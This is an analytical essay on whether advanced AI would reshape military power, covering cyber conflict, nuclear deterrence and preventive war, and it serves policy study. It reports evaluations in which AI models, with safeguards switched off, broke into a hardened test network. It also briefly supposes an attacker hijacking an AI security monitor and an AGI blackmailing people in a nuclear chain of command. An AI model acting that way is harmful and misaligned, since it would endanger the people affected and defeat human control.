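Suppose an army hides 20 real launchers among 380 decoys. The enemy's AI flags 90 percent of the launchers but also 10 percent of the decoys, so its list has 18 launchers and 38 decoys. If the enemy fired one missile at each target on the list, about two in three would hit a decoy. If the AI improved until it flagged only 1 percent of the decoys, the list would shrink to 18 launchers and about four decoys, and the deception would have failed. Cheap decoys therefore help only while they are hard for the enemy's sensors to distinguish from real launchers.

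RAND supports its forecast by pointing out that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This supports the forecast less than it might seem to, because delivery firms plan good routes every day even though finding the very best route is also NP-hard. A better argument is that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have. The direction RAND expects is therefore plausible where the hider controls what the sensors see, as in a forest full of decoys, but less plausible at sea or in a desert. Whether it holds for submarines and missile launchers needs separate treatment, because the answer matters so much for nuclear deterrence.

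### Centralised or decentralised command

Burdette and colleagues expect that even with cheap machine intelligence, armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aim and local units choose how to achieve it. They don't expect a single AI general to direct everything, or swarms to decide for themselves. A platoon at a river crossing can see that the bridge is damaged, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are two hours away, and making both cleverer wouldn't give either the other's information.

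*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates how AI could help a local unit. In its vignette, software sifts heat signatures and other reports for a Ukrainian soldier and flags a ravine as a possible artillery staging point. The soldier requests a strike while analysts at headquarters are still assessing the wider situation.

The forecast depends on communications staying unreliable or low in bandwidth. If every sensor could immediately send everything it recorded to headquarters, headquarters would know nearly as much as the platoon, and central control would look better. Ukraine's experience of jamming suggests that a strong enemy would prevent this. But jamming also encourages armies to make their drones more autonomous, so a force that kept mission command for its officers might still delegate more and more decisions to machines.

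### Cyber offence or cyber defence

Attackers currently have an advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reduce that advantage by writing new software with fewer flaws. They add that an attacker who took over a network's AI security monitor could gain access to everything it guards. To reduce the attackers' advantage, organisations would have to replace or repair their old software and secure the AI systems they use for defence.

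Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen some of the benefit. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, noted in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But every organisation that uses the software must still install the fixes.

Defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An AI defender that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does real harm, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can try again. Between September and late November, the NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that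 none of them exploited new kinds of weakness and that attackers often combined ready-made hacking software with cheap models that anyone can download.

For now, these attacks support the case for adoption, because the attackers didn't need the world's best model and their victims had neglected ordinary precautions. A well-run military network should be much harder to attack, and a British test in December gave the clearest evidence yet of what the best models can do to one.

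### The break-ins at Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI says this requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

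Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether models can find their own way through a company network that security experts have reviewed. The range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate areas for the fictional company's offices, network management and research, along with encrypted or signed traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

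Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without a login. AISI told it to take control of the research area's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, and gave it no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
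|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI was also struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. This supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

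Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI watching for and responding to intruders, so a model could attack conspicuously without being removed. According to Zorz, AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A router setup mistake also let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines meant to block them.

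Other features made the test harder, or at least different. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud services and no real users, who might have clicked on a false link. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money, better supporting software or a human helper could improve them.

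GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it can reliably break into this network, but every run attacked the same one, so it's unclear how many others it could break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Although the model was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run at Zero Energy, it was barely better at evading detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender. It scored 52 percent on evasion, and Sol scored 51 percent.

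### Whether software escapes the physical bottlenecks

Zero Energy is the best evidence against the adoption view because the attack needed no factory or trained crew and cost only $168. At that price, attacking 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000, a small fraction of the price of one Tomahawk cruise missile. A state with enough chips could run all 1,000 attacks on the same day. Weisiger's point about replacing equipment lost in battle hardly applies, since a failed attack leaves the attacker with nothing to rebuild.

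In cyberattack, a technical lead of a few months could also determine whether an attacker can get into an enemy's better-defended networks. The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint because forces need years to absorb AI. But between April and November, the best models went from breaking into a small, weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one. A follower seven months behind in November would have been roughly where the leader was in April.

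But followers can catch up within months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten. A military can't always time a war to fall within such a short lead. Zero Energy also imitates a company doing secret research, as AI laboratories do. If models can break into such places for $168, a rival with a good enough model may be able to steal the leader's next one, which would shorten the lead further.

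Breaking into a network is also only the first step in a military operation. An attacker who wants to blind an air-defence network has to learn how its radars work together, stay hidden until the right hour and keep the radars down long enough for aircraft to get through. AI may greatly speed up the first of these tasks. The aircraft still need fuel, crews and bombs, and if the radars are down for six hours, the aircraft have to be ready within that time. The bottlenecks constrain software least when the attacker's goal is itself in software, such as stealing designs or disrupting a payment system. When the aim is to take or hold territory, a cyberattack can make other forces more useful but can't replace them.

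An attack on many networks at once might still do so much damage that the victim could not recover in time to fight. That possibility separates this case from earlier technologies, and neither side has good evidence about it. Zero Energy provides little evidence either way, because recovering one password is much easier than keeping thousands of systems broken while their owners try to repair them.

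### Evidence that would favour each side

AISI plans a new version of the range that tests separately whether a model can break in from outside and whether it can spread once inside. If the best models succeed from outside while a competent security team hunts for them, the case for putting adoption first will be much weaker in cyber conflict. It would be weaker still if they could do this across many unfamiliar networks and keep their access for weeks. Failure against an alert defender would suggest that ordinary organisation and training still matter a great deal.

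Real attacks will also provide evidence. Burdette and colleagues' forecast implies that organisations which repair their software quickly should suffer fewer successful intrusions, even as attackers' models improve. If well-run networks are breached as often as neglected ones, the forecast is wrong or at least premature. If a state disabled most of an opponent's military networks and prevented their recovery for a month, that would be much stronger evidence for putting AGI first than any result from a cyber range.

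For physical forces, the key measure is how long a new AI model takes to make a difference at the front. If AI cut the time needed to design, test and mass-produce a new drone from three years to three months, the delays that Ding's and Weisiger's arguments depend on would be shrinking, and an AGI might shrink them further. If that time barely falls while AI models get much better, or if a force with older models and more drones keeps beating one with newer models and fewer drones, planners would be right to spend their next budget on factories and training.

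## Whether advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage through AI, because a state that can still destroy several of its enemy's cities is very hard to invade or coerce, however far behind it is in AI. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives the example of North Korea in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one defended it. An invader would now risk losing cities, and a richer economy or a better army wouldn't remove that risk.

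Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count most, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. By this reasoning, a country with AGI might still seize a strip of borderland that its rival hardly values, but it couldn't safely dictate who governs that rival.

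Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world. If AGI does threaten deterrence, they expect countries to take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, which would endanger everyone no matter who won the race.

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, blocking the launch order, or shooting down the missiles that survive. Missiles in silos matter less to the argument about AI because attackers already know where the silos are.

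### How complete a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker destroys all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so at least one submarine survives 41 percent of the time. At 99 percent per submarine, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 5 percent. That is still a frightening risk for the attacker, since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who spoke to 80,000 Hours about the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear deterrence he wrote with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. If the country also had 100 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each would miss at least one 63 percent of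 the time.

These figures may overstate the defender's chances, because the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. The attacker would use much the same sensors, software and plan against all five submarines. In the extreme case, the method works against every submarine or against none. If it has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one submarine survives falls from 41 percent to 10 percent, the same as if the country had only one. However, if the method fails, all five can retaliate. A country can protect itself by owning several kinds of nuclear weapons, because a breakthrough in sonar wouldn't help an attacker find missiles carried on trucks. Britain has less of this protection, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

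An attacker might settle for destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many academic theorists think that eliminating 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy regards this as a political dispute that technology can't resolve. If the American view is right, AI could affect a crisis well before it made it possible to destroy an entire arsenal, because a president who expected to lose fewer cities could threaten escalation more credibly.

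### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Even at its peak, the American network of seabed microphones could locate a submarine only to within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research body. Patrol aircraft then had nearly 30,000 square kilometres to search.

A detection also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 10 knots travels 18.5 kilometres in an hour, so an hour after a detection it could be anywhere in about 1,100 square kilometres, roughly the size of Hong Kong. After ten hours the area is about 108,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Iceland. Because the area grows with the square of the time, halving the delay leaves a quarter as much sea to search. AI could help by picking out fainter sounds and getting each detection to the hunters sooner. The hunters would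 still need an aircraft, ship or underwater drone near every submarine at the same moment.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines. Only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, looked useful, and he expects its gains to be incremental. In a talk at MIT, Sanchez dismissed quantum sensors, saying they don't address what currently limits detection. He thought satellites and lidar, which uses laser pulses, would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

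AGI might improve submarine detection, but some of the obstacles are physical. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite's radar might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. A captain can therefore defeat this method by going slow and deep, and better software wouldn't help because the radar data would contain no detectable wake.

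Navies can also use new technology to protect their own submarines. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because navies can install and maintain sensors more easily near home than across a distant ocean. China and Russia, whose submarines are easier to detect than American ones, keep them in "bastions", nearby seas that they guard with attack submarines, ships and aircraft. American submarines depend mostly on having tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. A navy can also fool listeners by playing submarine recordings underwater.

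Chinese researchers have reported that AI could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal point out in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* that this figure comes from a simulation with several layers of linked sensors, which China could build only in waters it controls or in narrow passages. The result suggests a threat to American attack submarines near Taiwan, but it is little evidence of one to missile submarines in the middle of the Pacific.

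Forecasts diverge more over longer periods. According to *See-through seas*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues concluded in *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study for the Australian National University, that the oceans would in most circumstances be "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s. Sanchez thinks a threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The next American missile submarines should still be at sea in the 2050s, so the navy can't ignore even the slower forecasts.

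An American lead in AI would probably endanger Russian and Chinese submarines before anyone could find American ones. The US Navy was already fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union still had other weapons, and it later made its submarines quieter. Quieter submarines might not be enough in future, and Fearon passes on a suggestion that Russia could put some in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could reach them.

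### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to searching the ocean, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China's military parades have also provided many pictures of launchers for training the AI.

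The attacker then has to hit each launcher before it gets away. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover that area. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could fly 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, in which case about 11 warheads would be enough. Both numbers would be lower if the launcher had to stay on roads, and if the attacker could track it continuously and correct the missile's aim in flight, one or two warheads might be enough.

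Continuous tracking is the difficult part. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land about 30 percent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Radar works at night and through cloud but costs more. According to a 2007 American estimate, 88 large radar satellites costing about $1 billion each could have watched an area 75 percent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching the 88 large ones would therefore take about 8,800 small ones and cost $44–88 billion, compared with about $88 billion for the large ones. The United States could still afford this. SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 communications satellites in orbit by April 2024.

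Defenders have cheap ways to respond, and most of them don't require advanced AI. They can hang nets over roads, park launchers in tunnels, build decoys or drive faster. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker must cover. In a crisis, they could also attack the satellites. During the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile disguised as an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite images couldn't have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. But the disguise would make the missile harder to guard, because a conspicuous armed escort would give it away.

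Mobile missiles look more vulnerable to AI than submarines do, at least until the countries that own them adapt. A country with a few dozen launchers and a small road network faces a greater risk than Russia does.

### Disrupting nuclear command

Nuclear command systems warn leaders of an attack, help them decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. The American system has more than 150 components, including infrared satellites, radars and airborne command posts. An attacker might use AI to find flaws in the software, blind the early-warning sensors or block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers such attacks the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. In December, OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network, which makes the threat harder to dismiss.

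Fearon points out that cutting communications with a nuclear arsenal disables it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. A cyberattack that damaged the weapons themselves might disable them for longer, but the defender could eventually repair or replace them.

Isolating the networks makes the first step much harder. Fearon recommends isolating them more strictly and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The attacker would probably also need secret access for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. An AI could build a simulated command network and practice attacking it thousands of times, but the simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system.

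Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and could survive even a direct nuclear hit.

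Fearon also considers an AGI that brainwashes or blackmails the people in the chain of command. He isn't sure what anyone could do about it, but he doubts that nuclear deterrence would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A missile from Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and travels at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help defenders predict its path, tell real warheads from decoys and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But if one surviving submarine fires 90 warheads and the defence stops 95 percent of them, four or five still get through. To have even a 50 percent chance of stopping all 90, the defence would need a 99.2 percent chance of stopping each one.

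Decoys make missile defence much harder. Software needs examples to learn to recognise them, and a rival can mislead it by hiding its decoys or changing how they behave in missile tests. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

A rival can also get around the defence. Hypersonic missiles can change direction in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country ahead of time, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. AGI might help customs officers find the devices, but a government planning a nuclear war would need to be sure they had found them all.

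Missile defence is more dangerous when combined with a first strike. If the strike leaves the victim with only five warheads, a defence with a 95 percent chance of stopping each one has a 77 percent chance of stopping them all. Showing that each route to undermining deterrence fails alone therefore does not show that they would fail together.

### Whether a very large lead in AI would change the answer

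Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success in an operation it could never rehearse. Fearon reaches much the same conclusion even for superintelligence. He argues that a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and that no AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without real tests.

Edward Geist of RAND goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, which developed the idea of AI as a "fog-of-war machine" that RAND later applied to conventional forces. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), Geist thinks mobility and complicated surroundings will still let forces avoid detection despite better sensors. He also argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be too hard for any computer.

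A commander on an ordinary battlefield can accept an imperfect answer, but an attacker who accepts one in a nuclear first strike may lose several cities. However, a problem that is too hard to solve in general may be manageable in a particular case, such as a country with six submarines, two bases and a few suitable roads. Winter-Levy isn't sure about going as far as Geist, and the case for deterrence doesn't require it, because missing information and the lack of a realistic test would remain obstacles even if the computation turned out to be easy.

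Pimpale makes the best case on the other side. Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been its cost rather than physics. By the mid-2030s, AI might do most of the engineering work behind satellites, underwater drones and interceptors and make military hardware ten times cheaper. A country with a large lead could then build all of them at once, while its rival paid the old prices for new missiles and submarines. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might also kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken leaders' reluctance to use them. (They would be of little use for blanketing an area in which a launcher might be hiding, so this depends on excellent tracking.)

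The cost figures support a weaker conclusion. In Pimpale's illustration, an attacking missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to the missile's price, but Pimpale imagines one that costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, rockets would become two or three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require cutting most of the manufacturing cost. That is possible, because the price of many components includes a lot of engineering, but it hasn't happened yet.

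Deterrence could fail temporarily if the country leading in AI turned it into usable weapons and sensors faster than its rival adapted. Thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors would take time to build, and the rival would see many of them being deployed. But Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice if new software got much more out of existing intelligence. Such a breakthrough would threaten mobile missiles more than submarines, because satellites already photograph the roads the missiles use, while most of the ocean has few sensors.

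Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. Even then, a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on a new system to have located all of China's. Lalwani doubts that any president would trust the system without question. The US government would also need time to test the system and change its war plans, though an overconfident leader might skip some of that work.

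### Why fear could be dangerous even if deterrence holds

Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn that a government could act on the fear of losing its second-strike capability even if that capability was safe. Washington would find it hard to reassure Beijing that it had no new method for finding launchers, because convincing proof would reveal how well its existing methods worked.

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could build more warheads and launchers, which would be expensive and would alarm its rivals. It could keep more weapons on alert or adopt launch on warning, firing before the enemy's warheads land. It could also give commanders authority to launch without new orders, so that an attack on its leaders or communications wouldn't prevent retaliation.

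Shorter deadlines and delegated authority make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch. Over 20 years, the risk of a launch is about 2 percent. If the two measures raise the chance per alarm to 1 in 100, the risk rises to about 18 percent. These odds are invented, but a country could clearly make itself less safe this way, especially if the first strike it feared was never feasible.

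Other precautions carry less of this danger. Quieter submarines, decoys and extra communication links help a country retaliate later, so its leaders can wait for better information. A government that trusts those forces also has less reason to hand its warning and launch decisions to AI. But the weaker nuclear powers would probably be the most frightened, and those that can't afford quiet submarines may find it much cheaper to put their missiles on alert.

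Pimpale expects such reactions to begin before anyone finishes building the systems that would make a first strike possible. Public talk of winning through AI could trigger these reactions sooner. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful with claims about wonder weapons and to keep talking to rivals about arms control and ways to avoid accidental escalation.

### Tests and intelligence that would help settle the matter

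Governments could learn a lot about how well their nuclear forces can hide from AI by trying to track those forces themselves. The US Navy, for example, could have an AI system analyse data from every available sensor and try to follow all its missile submarines at sea for a month, while their crews used decoys and changed speed and depth. It would be a serious warning if the system tracked most of the fleet continuously, though a few brief detections wouldn't mean much. China could run a similar trial with its mobile launchers and count how many disguised ones the software missed.

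Lalwani recommends rigorous reviews of nuclear command to find weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, particularly in cyberspace. The testers should face isolated networks and alert defenders, which the December test did not include. Missile defences should be tested against large salvos with decoys that their operators haven't seen before, since intercepting one expected target is weak evidence of how they would perform in a war.

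Most of these results would be secret, so outsiders would have to rely on indirect evidence. If Russia or China suddenly moved its submarines closer to shore, kept bombers in the air or built many more launchers, it might have lost confidence in its existing forces. Large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones would also be evidence. Software improvements would be much harder to detect, and a foreign intelligence service might need a source inside the agency using the software.

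An attacker would learn less from tests than a defender would. A country that discovers its submarines are too noisy can change them and test them again. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that rivals may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so an attacker can't be confident that its tracking software would work in a war. An attacker also can't rehearse striking another country's submarines, launchers and command posts all at once. Better AI might greatly improve the simulations, but a president would still have to decide whether to trust them enough to risk retaliation against American cities.

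## Whether the race could lead a state to attack first

A government could start a preventive war over AGI before anyone had built it. It would only have to believe that a rival was close to success, that the rival would then become much stronger, and that fighting now was safer than relying on the rival's goodwill afterwards.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. If two countries expect a war over a province to end with each holding half of it, they could divide it now and avoid the losses. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the political scientist Robert Powell gives two broad explanations of why states sometimes fight anyway. One state may know something that the other doesn't, such as how strong its army is, or a state may be unable to bind itself to keep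 a bargain. Theorists call this inability a commitment problem, and AGI could create one even between governments that hid nothing from each other.

Suppose China believes that an American company is a year from AGI and threatens to attack the company's data centres. Washington offers trade concessions and promises never to use AGI to coerce China. Even if the president is sincere, the United States could take back the concessions a year later, when China would be too weak to resist. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that if power shifts far and fast enough, the state that gains from the shift "is certain to want to renege". The other state foresees this, so it fights before it becomes too weak.

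Powell's condition for a war that no settlement can prevent is, in slightly simpler notation:

δ*R₂* − *R₁* > *B* − (*R₁* + *D₁*)

- *B* is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in future.
- *R₁* is what the rising state could expect from fighting now, after its war costs.
- *R₂* is what the rising state could expect from fighting in the next period, when it is stronger.
- *D₁* is what the declining state could expect from fighting now, after its war costs.
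- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next period compared with this one.

The left side is how much fighting power the rising state gains by waiting. The right side is what a war would destroy, and so what the two states together save by staying at peace.

To avoid war, the rising state must offer the declining one at least *D₁*. The rising state could give up everything it has today, but from the next period on it will accept nothing less than *R₂*, so the declining state can count on at most *B* − δ*R₂*. If *D₁* is larger than that, the declining state does better to fight. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition.

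### A worked case, and why belief decides it

Suppose a leader in AI and its rival have 100 units to divide, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war fought now. Once the leader has AGI, the rival's chance will fall to 20 percent. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 10 units. Both sides value the future as much as the present, so the discount factor, δ, is 1.

The leader could expect 40 from fighting now (50 less costs of 10) and 70 from fighting later (80 less the same costs). The left side of the condition is therefore 30 and the right side is 20, so no settlement can prevent a war. The rival gets 40 by fighting now and at most 30 by waiting.

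If the rival sees only an even chance that AGI will shift power in this way, its expected loss is 15, less than the 20 that would be lost in a war. The leader would still be willing to concede up to 60 to avoid a war if AGI turned out to make no difference, so waiting could bring the rival 45 on average, compared with 40 from fighting.

| Rival's belief that AGI will shift power | Expected loss of power | Most it can hope for by waiting | What it gets by fighting now | Better choice |
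|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 40 | Attack |
| 80% | 24 | 36 | 40 | Attack |
| 67% | 20 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 50% | 15 | 45 | 40 | Wait, if the leader offers enough |
| 20% | 6 | 54 | 40 | Wait, if the leader offers enough |

The rows differ only in the rival's belief. The rival attacks at 80 percent and has reason to wait at 50 percent, however capable the leader's AGI turns out to be. A leader who privately knew that its AGI was overrated would find this hard to prove, because a leader with a very good AGI would also claim that it was overrated.

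The speed of the loss matters as well as its size. If the rival lost the same 30 points over ten years, at three points a year, no single year's loss would come close to the losses from a war, and the two governments could adjust their bargain as they went along. Mazarr's forecast of many small steps towards superintelligence is reassuring for this reason, if leaders believe it.

### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

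Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examines what would push real governments towards such an attack. Their question is political, so they assume that rapid AI progress continues without trying to predict whether it will. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

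The risk of a first attack depends partly on how much leaders expect AGI to shift power. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a government that is behind may think it has time to catch up. If leaders believed that adoption matters more than invention, the world would therefore be somewhat safer, even if they were wrong.

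The decision to attack would also depend on how well the attack would work. A strike on a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but the researchers and copies of the model stored elsewhere may survive. A strike that delayed an AGI by six months would be worth much less to the attacker than one that stopped it for ten years, unless the attacker expected to catch up within those six months.

The attack also has drawbacks for the attacker, including retaliation, lost trade and angry allies. Their severity depends heavily on the method of attack. A hidden cyberattack may do the attacker little harm, while a missile strike on another nuclear power could bring retaliation that destroys the attacker's cities.

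The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes expecting the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger. An American AGI would also weaken Britain's relative position, but nobody expects Britain to attack American data centres. A Chinese leader who already expected a war over Taiwan would see less to lose by fighting early.

In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites. A State Department study had judged that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify great risks, and the Soviet Union had shown no interest in joint action. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, whereas American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack based on their estimates might have missed the plant that mattered most.

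By contrast, all four variables favoured an attack when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Israeli government thought an Iraqi nuclear bomb would threaten the country's survival. The reactor was a single building above ground, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was busy fighting Iran. The bombs destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then began a larger, secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

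A Chinese or American AGI project looks more like the Chinese nuclear case in cost and in how hard it would be to destroy, but it could look more like the Israeli case in how much leaders fear the result. This combination is new, and nuclear history offers little guidance on which consideration would matter more in a decision to attack.

### Why a state with AGI might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is "low in absolute terms". They also found that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of their paper, reaches the same conclusion.

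The leader may have reason to attack first, although most of the debate concerns a follower attacking out of fear. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, so it has less reason to doubt that a rival's would be powerful. Its AGI may also have lowered the cost of war. Suppose the leader in the worked case now wins 80 percent of the time and expects to drop back to 50 percent when its rival catches up, the same loss of 30. If AGI has cut the total cost of a war from 20 to 10, the leader gains from attacking once it is more than one-third sure that the rival will catch up.

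The United States was in roughly this position before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and it did not attack, though some Americans wanted it to. In August 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly said the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. This is only one case, and a state that expected its AGI to bring a quick, easy victory would be more tempted to attack than the United States was with its few bombs.

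Clark concludes from the RAND work that telling political leaders how powerful AI could become seems obviously right but makes those who believe it more likely to consider an attack. Keeping them ignorant is hardly a good alternative, since they might panic when they found out, but the way they are told matters. Seven months after Clark wrote this, his own company published its paper on locking in an American lead over China, and Chinese officials can read that paper too.

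Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less likely to attack first, according to another RAND paper, which Argentina's defence university summarises under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. A government that doesn't know what AGI will do may imagine the worst and feel pressure to act. It may also refuse to take a great risk when nobody can say how large the danger is or when it will come. In the worked case, uncertainty favours peace because the rival averages over the possible outcomes. Real leaders may instead prepare for the worst outcome, particularly if they think their country's survival is at stake.

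### The fear of being "trampled"

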